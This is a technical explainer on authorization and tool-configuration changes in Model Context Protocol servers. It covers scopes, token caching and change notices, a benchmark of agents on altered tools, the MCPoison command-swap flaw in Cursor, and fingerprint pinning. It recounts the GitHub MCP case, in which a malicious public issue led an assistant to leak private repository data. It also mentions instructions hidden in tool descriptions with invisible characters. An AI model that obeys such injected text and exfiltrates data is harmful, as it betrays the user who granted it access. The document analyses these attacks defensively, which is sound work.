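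The token meets all four limits, since it has the right issuer and audience and a normal scope and lifetime. But the developer agreed to let the proxy read the documents for one application, and the proxy has applied that consent to another. The store cannot detect this because it cannot distinguish between the applications behind the proxy.

Before the proxy sends the browser to the store, it must check whether the user has approved this particular application and, if not, show its own consent page. The page must name the application, the scopes it requests and the return address that will receive the code. The proxy must accept only a return address that exactly matches the registered one. It must also wait until the user has approved before setting the cookie that tracks the login, because otherwise an attacker can build a link that bypasses the consent page.

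Deprecating dynamic registration will probably not end this problem, since an attacker can publish a metadata document as easily as anyone else. The document does give the consent page a domain name to show, and an operator can restrict which domains to accept.

### Starting small and asking for more

The tracker requested only `tickets:read` in its first reply, so the assistant can find the ticket about order 1042 but can't comment on it. If the developer asks for a comment, the tracker returns status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the required scope, such as `tickets:comment`. In a process called step-up authorization, the host then sends the developer through the login again, gets a token that covers both scopes and repeats the call. The host should give up after a few failed attempts.

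The alternative is to request every permission at the start. This avoids interruptions, but anyone who steals the token gets all of those permissions, and revoking it stops all the user's work. The logs also become less useful, because nobody can tell from a full-access token what the user meant to do.

The server determines which scopes to request at each step. It can request only those the current call needs, or add related ones that people usually need soon afterwards. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends adding related scopes to reduce the number of logins. That seems sensible for reading and searching, but less so if a token for comments can then also delete.

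A missing `scope` in the tracker's first reply can undo much of the benefit, because the host then requests every scope in the tracker's published list of supported scopes. The guidance justifies this because a general-purpose host cannot know which scopes it needs, and the user can decide on the consent page. This reasoning holds only if the list is short. The list is meant to contain the minimum for basic use, and the first mistake the guidance warns against is publishing every possible scope there.

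Step-up authorization only adds scopes. When the host requests a new scope, it also requests the old ones again, because the new token would otherwise lack them. An assistant that needed to delete a duplicate ticket on Monday may therefore still have the right to delete on Friday. A host could return to the small initial scope at the start of each task, but this would require more logins.

Since the tracker can vary its tool list by caller, it can also hide the tool for deleting tickets from an assistant with read access. A model can't be led to call a tool it has never seen. But a hidden tool also never triggers a step-up, so the user is never asked to grant the missing scope. It is therefore better to hide only the tools that the agent should never use, and to leave visible those it may need later. A server that varies its list should mark it as private, using a setting introduced in the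 July revision, so that shared caches don't give one user's list to another. The server must still check the scope on every call, because a caller can send the name of a tool that wasn't on its list.

### Counting what a token reaches

Suppose the tracker holds 12 projects with 500 tickets each. It offers five actions: reading, commenting, editing, deleting and managing members. The developer's account may perform all of them in every project, which makes 60 combinations of action and project. The assistant only needs to read and comment in the web shop's project. Here is what a thief could do with different tokens:

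| Token | Combinations | Tickets open to reading | Tickets open to deletion | Time left to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key with the account's full rights | 60 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Until someone revokes it |
| One-hour token, all scopes | 60 | 6,000 | 6,000 | At most an hour |
| One-hour token, read and comment | 24 | 6,000 | 0 | At most an hour |
| One-hour token, read and comment, one project | 2 | 500 | 0 | At most an hour |

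A short lifetime helps against a thief who finds the token in an old log, but an hour is long enough for a program to copy the tickets automatically. Removing the dangerous actions prevents the token from being used to delete tickets, but all 6,000 can still be read. Only limiting the token to one project reduces that number. A scope such as `tickets:read` specifies an action but not which tickets it covers, so the limit in the last row is available only if the tracker's operator has built a way to grant access by project.

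The table omits the audience because all four tokens are for the tracker alone. If the company's wiki also accepted them, every row would have to include the wiki's pages.

The last column doesn't matter for a misled agent, because the host keeps renewing the token. The other columns show the most the agent could do if the host allowed every call. Replacing a permanent key with a one-hour token that has the same rights therefore doesn't change what the agent can do.

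### The GitHub case of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what a broad access grant means in practice. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, then connected Claude Desktop to it through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can file an issue (a ticket) on a public repository, so they filed one containing instructions to an agent.

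The user then asked the assistant, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The assistant read the malicious issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leak included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The researchers used their own test account, so the case shows that the attack was possible but isn't evidence that anyone had suffered it.

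The server's code had no bug. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server acted with the user's account, so the agent could reach whatever the user could. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes this as blanket access to read and write in both public and private repositories. It attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", but the tools in the demonstration were genuine and worked as intended, and only the text of the issue was malicious.

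The token was valid and had not been stolen, and the agent used it at the service it was meant for. The task only required reading the issues of one public repository, so a token limited to that would have given the agent nothing private to leak. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching.

### Misuse within the scope

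A narrow scope would have stopped the GitHub attack because the task was narrow, but other tasks need broader access. The web shop's assistant has to read tickets and comment on them, so it needs both scopes. If text in a customer's ticket causes it to post other people's orders in a comment, every call is within its scope. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article from the authorization company Permit.io, argues that OAuth scopes cannot decide whether an action should run at a particular moment. Permit.io sells software for that decision, but the point is correct, because a scope contains no information about why the agent is posting a comment or where the text came from.

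Invariant Labs, which also sold such software, proposed a rule in the host's environment that lets an agent work with only one repository per session. The rule depends on what the agent has already done, so a fixed scope cannot express it. It would have stopped the leak even with the broad token, because the agent had to access a second repository. However, the rule hinders developers whose work spans several repositories, and it does not protect a secret in the same repository as the malicious issue.

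Another proposal is to show the agent only text from people who have write access to the code. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls the idea interesting but crude, since it would hide many useful bug reports submitted by outsiders. The article also describes least-privilege tokens as a mitigation, but doubts that a complete fix exists.

Despite this objection, scopes can prevent this kind of theft. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison described the case as an example of his lethal trifecta, with one server supplying all three capabilities. An attacker needs all three, so a scope that removes any one of them stops the theft, however well the malicious text works on the model. If the web shop's assistant only looks up tickets and a person writes the replies, its token can omit `tickets:comment`. The assistant then can't post orders where customers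 can read them, though its search text would still reach the tracker's operator. Scopes fail when a single task needs all three capabilities. The team then has to split the work between agents with different tokens, or put rules on individual calls in the host.

### What servers actually use

Many tool servers don't use OAuth at all. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, reported a study by the security company Astrix of open-source MCP servers on GitHub. The team downloaded the README files of 5,205 repositories and had a language model classify the credentials they mentioned:

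| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that require credentials | 88% |
| Servers that use static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Servers with credentials of unknown type | 26.4% |
| API keys passed through environment variables | 79% |

The 5,200 servers in the study's title is probably too high a count, because about 30% of the downloaded repositories turned out not to contain a real server, which would leave some 3,600. OAuth's 8.5% share is also uncertain, because the model could not identify the credentials of a large "unknown" group. OAuth's share would be about 35% if every server in that group used it, and about 14% if the group were left out. Astrix sells credential management and so has an interest in the result, but static keys would remain in the majority even if all the unknown servers used OAuth.

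An environment variable is the standard place under MCP for a local server's key, so the 79% figure is less worrying than it looks. The problem is that the keys themselves tend to grant broad access and stay valid for years. Astrix released a free tool that fetches the key from a protected store when the server starts. Skverer acknowledges that this keeps the key out of configuration files but doesn't narrow its access or make it expire sooner.

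Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many of the services behind tool servers don't support OAuth, so the user has to supply a long-term key. According to Skverer, thousands of developers also copied the pattern of the first sample servers for MCP, which used broad GitHub tokens and plain database passwords. His team tried to sort the servers' tools into sensitive and harmless ones, but the README files did not contain enough information. A user who wants to choose a narrow key from the same documentation will have the same difficulty.

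A server can use OAuth without applying all four limits. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login services, reported in September that developers still widely omit the `resource` parameter and the audience check, more than a year after `resource` became mandatory. It gives no count, so the extent of the problem is unclear.

In May 2026 the NSA similarly found that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with a login often do not distinguish between permission to read and permission to change or delete. It also criticized MCP for leaving the expiry, renewal and revocation of tokens to implementers. The agency was writing about the November 2025 revision, but the criticism still largely applies because the current revision still recommends short-lived access tokens without requiring them.

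The NSA recommends that organizations using MCP search their own networks for tool servers that accept requests without a login. It also advises them to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identity behind it. Token passthrough would make these logs unreliable. For sensitive messages, the NSA suggests cryptographic signatures with an expiry time and protection against replay. Someone who stole a token could not produce such a signature without also having the signing key. MCP does not define a format for these signatures, so the host's developers and the server's operator would have to agree on one.

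## How tool configuration changes while an agent is running

The tools behind an access token can change while the token's limits stay the same. A colleague may edit the project file, the publisher of `@example/db-server` may release a new version, or the tracker's operator may rewrite a tool description. These changes reach the web shop's assistant at different times, and the host can detect some much more easily than others.

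### Five routes of change

| What changes | Who causes it | When it takes effect | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry in the configuration file | Anyone who can edit the file | When the host rereads the file and restarts or reconnects the server | The old and new text of the entry |
| The tool definitions | The server's operator or author | When the host next fetches the list | The old and new definitions, if it kept the old ones |
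| The server's package | The package's publisher | When the host next starts the server | The same command as before, plus any changed definitions |
| An address or credential | The developer, an administrator or a login service | At the next connection, restart or login | The new value, but often not what it permits |
| The server's code behind an unchanged definition | The server's operator or author | At the next call | Only the results |

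A developer can easily inspect a configuration file, since it is text on their own disk and usually has a version history, but they may still miss an edit. Pulling the latest code mid-session can also bring in a colleague's change to the project's configuration file. If the host has already started its servers, it may keep using them until it rereads the file, and until then the file won't match the running agent.

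New tool definitions come from the server, so nothing on the laptop has to change. The team often wants this. IBM's tool server for business decisions makes each decision service a company has deployed available as a tool. According to Glama's *Dynamic Tool Updates*, the server checks every 30 seconds for new, removed or modified services and notifies the connected hosts.

Visual Studio Code's *MCP configuration reference* includes an entry for `@playwright/mcp@latest`. Like the unversioned package in the example file, this entry can start a new release even if nobody has edited the configuration. Hosts should restart a local server that crashes, so a crash in the middle of a task can be enough to bring in new code. Under the current revision of MCP, servers should identify themselves in every result. This can reveal an update if the server reports it honestly, but the server supplies the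 information itself and could misreport it.

Credentials can change without an edit to the file too, because it contains only the placeholder `${TRACKER_TOKEN}`. A team can also have Claude Code run a script that produces the headers for each connection. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a call then returns status 401 or 403, Claude Code runs the script again, reconnects and retries the call once. The credential can therefore differ between two attempts at the same call. If a server rejects a stored login that Claude Code cannot renew, Claude Code tries once without a token. If that succeeds, the server's tools keep working while the developer is signed out. The tool list may change with a new token.

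The host has the least information about a change when only the server's code changes. In *Using notifications/tools/list_changed*, a discussion among MCP developers, one developer observed that servers seem to send a change notice only when a tool's name, parameters or description changes. This fits the notice's purpose, which is to report changes to the list of tools. If the tracker's operator rewrites the search function but not its definition, a new copy of the list is identical to the old one.

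### How a host learns of a changed list

Under the 2026-07-28 revision, a host can fetch the list again when its copy gets old, subscribe to change notices, or do both.

Every complete reply to `tools/list` must include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the host may treat the list as fresh. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines a fresh list by this condition:

```text
now < t_received + ttlMs
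```

Here `t_received` is the host's local time when the reply arrived. With a `ttlMs` of 300,000, a list that arrives at 10:00 is fresh until 10:05. After that, the host should fetch the list again when it next needs it, rather than poll in the background. `ttlMs` is only a hint, and the operator may still change the tools at 10:01. The host may fetch early if a call fails unexpectedly, and may keep using an old list if the server is unreachable.

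The `cacheScope` setting controls whether a list is private. If it is `public`, a company gateway may store the list and give it to any user. A shared list can stay in use longer than its `ttlMs`, because each host counts that time from when the reply arrives. For example, if a gateway holds a five-minute list for four minutes and then passes it on with the same `ttlMs`, the host may use it until it is nine minutes old.

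Long tool lists arrive in pages, and each page is timed separately. If the operator changes the tools while the host is between pages, the host can receive a tool twice or miss it. A host that needs a consistent list should start again from the first page.

To learn of changes sooner, the host opens a long-lived request called `subscriptions/listen` and specifies which notices it wants. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) requires the server to acknowledge the request first, with a list of the notices it has agreed to send. It must not send any others. Under earlier revisions, servers could send notices that the host had not requested. A notice about tools looks like this:

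```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed",
  "params": {
    "_meta": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/subscriptionId": 1 }
  }
}
```

The notice makes the host's copy stale immediately, even if `ttlMs` hasn't expired. It doesn't identify which tool changed or how, so the host has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one.

Notices can also fail to arrive. Under MCP, servers that support notices should send them but are not required to. According to the MCP documentation for Python developers, if the stream breaks, the server does not resend what the host missed, so the host has to subscribe again and fetch the list. The TypeScript development kit never reopens a stream automatically, according to MCP's *Subscribe to changes*. Difficulty with long-lived streams was one reason for introducing `ttlMs`. According to the MCP proposal for it, a host also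 cannot determine from notices alone whether a list changes once a day or every second.

The maintainers advise that servers return unchanged tools in the same order each time. This makes lists easier to cache and helps model providers reuse earlier work on identical text at the start of the context. A reload that changes the tool definitions can prevent this reuse. Claude Code warns the user if reloading plugins would make the model reread the conversation on the next message, and it then reloads them only if the user forces it.

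A server's list of tools may change over time, but it must not vary between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. Two developers with the same permissions who request the list at the same moment should therefore get the same tools, whatever their assistants have done so far. If their lists differ, probably either one is out of date or the server is breaking this rule.

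In the published Model Context Protocol (MCP) sequence for tool changes, the server notifies the host, the host requests the tool list, and the server returns the updated tools. No step lets a user accept or reject them. MCP advises hosts to let a person deny tool calls, but a new tool description can reach the model before any call. A host can add an approval step between fetching the definitions and showing them to the model.

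### Three ways to reload

Suppose the host fetched the tracker's tools at 10:00. At 10:20, while the assistant is working on order 1042, the operator adds a required `visibility` argument to the comment tool and introduces a tool for deleting tickets. What happens next depends on how the host reloads the tools.

The host can keep its 10:00 snapshot until it restarts. This keeps the model's set of tools stable and the deletion tool out of its context. But the model's next comment fails because the server now requires an argument that the snapshot doesn't include. When the host restarts, it loads all the changes made since the last start at once, possibly without anyone having reviewed them. *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool*, an article on tianpan.co, says that most agent programs fetch the list once per session to limit overhead, but it gives no figures.

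A host that applies changes at once avoids the failed comment. The model sees the new argument and can fill it in, but it also gains the deletion tool halfway through a task that the developer started without it. The client in Spring's software library for AI applications works this way, always retrieving the current tools from the server (Spring, 2025). The editor Zed added automatic reloading in December 2025. The notes on that change, *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, describe it as an improvement for developers, and it clearly is one for someone who is writing a server and changing its tools every few minutes.

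The third method holds the new definitions back until someone accepts them. Until then, the deletion tool stays unavailable, and the person deciding can compare the old and new versions. Comments may fail during the wait, as they do with a snapshot, and even a harmless correction to a description is delayed. Someone also has to know that a change is waiting.

### What current hosts do

Claude Code applies new definitions at once. When a notice arrives in an interactive terminal session, Claude Code fetches the updated list without reconnecting to the server. In scripted runs, it refreshes only the tools, not any prompts or other resources the server offers. If a refresh fails, it keeps the old list until a later refresh succeeds.

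For servers on the current revision, Claude Code limits how often it reopens a broken notice stream. If the stream closes within ten seconds, Claude Code tries three more times and then gives up for that connection. If streams last longer but keep closing, as is common with serverless hosting, it reopens them up to five times in an hour and then waits about six hours before trying again. In both cases, the user keeps the last fetched tools and can reconnect the server manually to get changes sooner. A host that applies changes immediately may therefore still use an outdated tool list for hours.

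A new session may still start with an old tool list. Claude Code has an optional discovery cache, which Anthropic has switched on for some accounts. With the cache on, Claude Code can load a remote server's tools from a list saved in an earlier session. It then connects to the server only when the model first calls one of those tools.

Claude Code also changes servers through plugins, which are packages of extensions that can include tool servers. If the user enables or disables a plugin during an interactive session, the host connects or disconnects that plugin's servers when the change takes effect. Plugin servers whose configurations have not changed stay connected. Moving the session to another directory can also connect or disconnect servers, because the new directory's settings may enable different plugins.

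In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports behaviour that differs from this documentation. The user's test server starts with one tool. When the model calls it, the server adds a second tool and sends a notice of the change. In Cursor, the second tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted, and the user reports the same result in Claude Code. The rules now forbid a tool call from changing the list as a side effect, but that does not explain why the hosts ignored the notice. A single report cannot establish how the newest versions behave, so a team that depends on either behaviour can repeat the test with a two-tool server.

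In Visual Studio Code, a server must restart after its configuration changes before the editor can discover its tools. According to Visual Studio Code's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code*, an experimental setting, `chat.mcp.autoStart`, makes the restart automatic. The editor asks the user to confirm trust in a new or changed server before it starts, unless the user starts it directly from the configuration file. If the user refuses, the chat continues without that server's tools. According to GitHub's instructions for its Copilot assistant, the editor also stores the tools it discovers for later sessions. Users can clear these cached tools.

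In company workspaces, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of each approved server's tools and their inputs until an administrator reviews and publishes an update, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. On Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator can compare the old and new versions of changed actions, and new actions are off by default. Calls may still work after a compatible change on the server, such as an added optional argument, but other changes can make them fail. The error message doesn't prompt the user to request an update, and OpenAI doesn't alert the administrator that one is waiting. People in the workspace may therefore learn of a change only when a task stops working.

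A user testing a server in ChatGPT's developer mode has more direct control. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, the user refreshes the app to get new tools, descriptions and server instructions. In both cases the snapshot covers only what the server publishes, so the operator can still replace the server's code.

### Harm without an attacker

A host often discovers that its tool list is stale when a call fails. If the tracker's operator has removed a tool, the server returns an "Unknown tool" error. Hosts may pass such errors to the model, but the model is less likely to recover from them than from an error such as an invalid date. The host can help by fetching the list again before the model chooses another tool.

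An outdated tool description is worse when the old call still works. Suppose the operator changes the default for new comments from internal to public and explains this in the tool's description. The assistant still has the old description, so it posts a note for colleagues about order 1042 without specifying who may read it. The tracker reports success, and customers can now read the note.

Tool configuration can change while a call is running. Claude Code gives a local server on macOS or Linux about half a second to exit before forcing it to stop, so a reload can interrupt a database query. With a remote server, a broken response stream loses the request in progress. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol removes the earlier way of resuming such a stream, so the host must resend the call as a new request. If an issue tracker created a ticket before the connection broke, the second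 request creates a duplicate. A host that trusts the tracker could check `idempotentHint` before repeating the call.

A long tool call may also still be running when the configuration reloads. Claude Code moves a call in the main conversation to the background after two minutes by default, and the model continues with other work. By the time the result arrives, the tool that produced it may have a different definition or no longer be in the list. Similarly, if a server asks the user a question during a call, the server may change before the host sends the answer.

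The model can also call a tool that it has never been shown. According to the tianpan.co article, names such as `create_issue` are common enough for a model to guess. If the tracker has just added that tool and the host still has an old list, the guessed call succeeds. A `tools/call` request contains the tool's name but no reference to the list it came from, so the server cannot distinguish a guessed name from a listed one. The article gives no data on how often this happens.

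The article's simplest remedy is for the host to refuse calls to any tool missing from its current list. When the host is notified that the list has changed, it can also wait for the new list before sending another call. A stricter remedy would include a fingerprint of the list in each call so that the server could reject calls based on an outdated list, but MCP has no field for this and both sides would have to add one. The article also suggests that servers record which tools they have shown in each session, but this fits poorly with the July revision of MCP, which no longer has sessions.

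### How well agents work with changed tools

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how often servers change and how the changes affect agents. They collected 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and dropped another 22.1%. The average server also gained tools and arguments, and its descriptions got longer.

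Liu and colleagues tested remote servers from 1,869 repositories every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Based on the error types, they attribute most of the decline to compatibility problems from updates, but some owners may have abandoned their servers.

From these histories, the team derived 11 kinds of change:

| Level | Kinds of change |
|---|---|
| Tool | Adding a tool; replacing one; deleting one; integrating the functions of existing tools |
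| Argument | Adding flexibility, such as a price filter; changing constraints; removing arguments; restructuring the interface |
| Description | Rewriting the tool's description; rewriting an argument's description; rewriting both together |

Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so the team had Claude Opus 4.5 modify the source code of 123 working servers. The model made one kind of change per round, with instructions to preserve the original functions, and another model tested the result. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers (the early stage), after three rounds of changes (middle) and after five (late). A typical task put about 26 tools in the context and needed four or five calls. A further model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored how well each agent had completed the task on a scale from 1 to 10:

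| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Change, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
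| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Nine of the twelve models did worse at the late stage. Of the other three, Llama 3.3 and the smallest Qwen model had scored below 4 from the start, so their scores had little room to fall. Claude Opus 4.6 started level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its score fell much less.

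In these three models' failures, errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by roughly 35%, while invalid calls and poor choices of tool did not rise significantly. In one example, a user wanted morning train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. The original agent searched for trains between the cities and got a perfect score. A rewritten argument description, which was true like the original, mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. With this description, the agent looked up the codes first, searched only one pair of stations, and scored 5.

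Adding a tool lowered the score the most, by 0.96 points, followed by integrating tools (0.90) and rewriting a tool's description (0.81). Deleting a tool lowered it by only 0.13 points, but this probably understates the risk, because the model making the changes had to keep the servers' main functions intact. A real operator may delete a tool that someone's task depends on.

The benchmark compares separate runs, each using one version of the servers throughout, so no agent sees a tool change in the middle of a task. The lower scores therefore show that the altered tools were harder to use for these tasks. They don't measure how well an agent abandons an existing plan, which could be harder still because the old definitions and results may remain in its context.

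The choice of tasks also favours the original servers, because the team kept only tasks that a model had rated as highly solvable with the original tools. In a check on 50 old versions of real servers, GPT-5.4 also scored lower with the old versions (6.63) than with the current ones (7.56). Part of the decline in the main test may therefore come from a mismatch between tasks and tools, whichever version is newer. But users have the same problem when they write instructions or scripts for one version of a server and then get another.

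Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 additional software for reflection, planning or memory at the late stage. Memory helped most, raising the score from 6.24 to 6.71 and recovering about half of what the model had lost. They did not report results for the same additions with the original servers, so the gain may reflect a generally better agent much more than better adaptation to change.

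## What an approval covers after the tool has changed

When a developer approves a tool server, the host records what they approved so that it doesn't have to prompt them again. For `orders-db`, the record might contain only the entry's name, or it might also contain the command that starts the server, the package version, or the full text of every tool definition. After a reload, its contents determine which changes take effect without a new approval.

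### Name, publisher, version or exact content

| What the approval is tied to | What can change under the same approval |
|---|---|
| The entry's name | The command, the address, the package and the tools |
| The publisher | Anything in a later release from that publisher |
| The version | The packages that the release depends on, and the code of a remote server |
| The exact content | Anything that the host left out of its record |

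Approval by name is the most convenient option because the server keeps working through every update, but the name can stay the same when the server changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in an August 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry. For 40.6% of them, the description or the destination had changed between versions while the identifiers stayed the same. About 370 servers had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan did not contact the servers, so many of these moves may only be changes of hosting provider. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the count leaves out changes to the tools.

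A loose approval can still be reasonable. A team that writes its own server could approve the publisher once and rely on its normal code reviews for later releases.

### Rug pulls

A rug pull is a harmful change that someone makes to a tool or server after a user has approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes it as something the tool's provider does, but a thief with the provider's password or a colleague who edits the project file can do the same. The change may be new server code, a new address or a poisoned tool definition.

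Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, list two less obvious ways a tool can change after approval. An operator may restore an older version that has a known flaw, or may expand the tool's abilities over many sessions in steps that each look minor. Gradual expansion is a problem for any host that compares a tool only with its last approved version. If a reviewer has accepted nine small changes, the next comparison shows only the tenth. A host that also keeps the original definition can show the reviewer the combined change.

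All these forms exploit the gap between checking something and using it, a familiar source of flaws in ordinary software. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes how this gap arises in MCP, where a server may behave differently after an audit because tool descriptions aren't tied to a version or a hash. A program can close such a gap by repeating the check at the moment of use, or by keeping what it checked and using exactly that. A host can do either with a tool definition, because it has the text, and it can also keep a local server's files. But it never receives a remote server's code, so it can't check or keep that code.

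### MCPoison

Until July 2025, the code editor Cursor tied its approvals to names. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point explained how an attacker could exploit this flaw, which the company called MCPoison.

When a developer opened a project, Cursor searched the project's `.cursor` folder for tool server entries. It asked the developer before using a new entry, then recorded the approval under the entry's name without the command or its arguments. An attacker who could write to the shared repository could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the name. The new command ran without a prompt when the colleague next fetched the code or reopened Cursor, and again every time they opened the project. Check Point's researchers used this to gain lasting remote control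 of the victim's machine in a demonstration.

Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), confirms that the swap worked "without triggering any warning or re-prompt". MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected and states that the attacker needed write access to either a branch the victim used or files on the victim's machine.

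That requirement limits the danger somewhat, because anyone who can write to a repository can also put harmful code into the project. But such code usually runs only when somebody builds or starts the project, while the swapped command ran as soon as a developer opened the project.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a prompt and took effect only if the user approved it.

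The fix ties the approval to the text of the entry. In the web shop's file, such a check would catch a new `command` and presumably a new `url`. But the unchanged line `npx -y @example/db-server` can still start different code later, and the tracker's operator can still publish different tools at the same address.

### How pinning works

Pinning means recording exactly what someone approved and refusing anything that differs. For a tool definition, the host can do it in five steps:

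1. Select the fields. The record should cover everything that can influence the model or the host's permission rules: the tool's name, title, description, input schema (with the description of each argument) and annotations. It should also identify the server, by its address or by the command that starts it. It can leave out values such as `ttlMs`, which say nothing about the tool.
2. Put the fields in a standard form. A server can send the same JSON definition with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces between them. The host sorts the fields and removes that spacing, so that equal definitions become identical text.
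3. Compute a hash of the text. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. A change to a single character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same one.
4. Store the fingerprint with the approval. The host should also keep the full text, because a fingerprint reveals that something has changed but not what.
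5. Compare at each reload. The host repeats the first three steps with the new definition before the model receives it, and accepts the definition only if the fingerprints match.

In short:

```text
fingerprint = SHA-256(standard_form(server, name, title, description,
                                    inputSchema, annotations))

accept only if fingerprint_now = fingerprint_approved
```

Hashes of a description can be compared reliably only if the text is put into the same standard form before each hashing, and this is easy to get wrong. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, checked 781 stored verdicts on servers by recomputing the hashes of their descriptions. The program that stored the hashes had first removed leading and trailing spaces, but the check did not, so it wrongly reported 34 descriptions as changed.

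Removing too much from a tool description before hashing it is worse than removing too little. An attacker can hide instructions in the description using invisible characters. If the host strips these characters before it computes the hash but passes the original text to the model, the model receives the instructions and the hash still matches. The host should therefore hash exactly the text that the model will receive, and make invisible characters visible when it shows a person what changed.

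The host can protect approved fingerprints by storing them in the developer's own settings, outside the project. In the MCPoison attack, the attacker could write to the repository. If the fingerprints had been stored there and nobody had reviewed changes to them, the attacker could have replaced the command and its fingerprint together.

### One change caught and one missed

Suppose the team has approved the tracker's tool for adding comments. In standard form, with the input schema and the server's address left out here, its definition reads:

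```json
{"annotations":{"destructiveHint":false},"description":"Add a comment to a ticket. Comments are internal unless visibility is public.","name":"add_comment"}
```

The operator decides that new comments should be public by default and changes the second sentence to "Comments are public unless visibility is internal." At the next reload, the host computes a different fingerprint and holds back the new definition. The developer can see the old and new sentences and decide whether the assistant should still have the tool.

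Keeping the old definition protects the model from poisoned instructions in a new one, but it doesn't restore a remote server's old behaviour. The tracker has already changed, so if the host kept offering the old definition while waiting for a decision, the assistant would again publish internal notes by accident. The host should therefore also block calls to a changed tool until someone has decided whether to approve the change.

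Now suppose the operator makes the same change in the server's code but doesn't touch the description. The definition is still identical to the approved one, so the fingerprints match and the host accepts it. The next comment about order 1042 is public. The description is now false, and pinning cannot detect this.

Both situations occur in real servers. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of GitHub's MCP server that both accept a request to create a repository when only its name is given. Version 1.3.0 makes the repository public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. The definitions differ, so a pin would flag an upgrade or a downgrade between them. Two releases of the reference server for Git, the version-control program, are harder to tell apart because they publish the same relevant definition, even though the same call can have a different effect in each.

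To detect such changes, a host has to test what the tools do. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a method that sends fixed calls to a tool and compares the replies with those from the day of approval. In tests on 16 servers, the same seven tools had drifted in every comparison from day 22 onward, while every server still reported its original version number. Replies can also differ for harmless reasons. A tool for current conditions correctly gave a different reading each time, and another tool appeared to change after 69 days only because something had changed on the computer that ran the test. Probing works better for tools that read data than for tools that write it, since a test call to `add_comment` would post a real comment.

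### Pinning the code of a local server

For a local server, the host or the team can also pin the code, but naming a version in the configuration may not be enough.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports a case from the security company Corelight. An administrator's workstation ran one fixed release of an MCP server for five weeks, and nobody edited the configuration. During that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the other packages its code relies on. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and MCP's own development kit. The project had a lock file, which lists the exact dependencies with their hashes, but the launcher didn't use it and fetched the packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

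Corelight then installed five servers once from their lock files, turned off update checks, and started the installed copies directly. Over the next two weeks, the workstation started these servers 457 times, and each time the installed packages matched the list from the day of installation.

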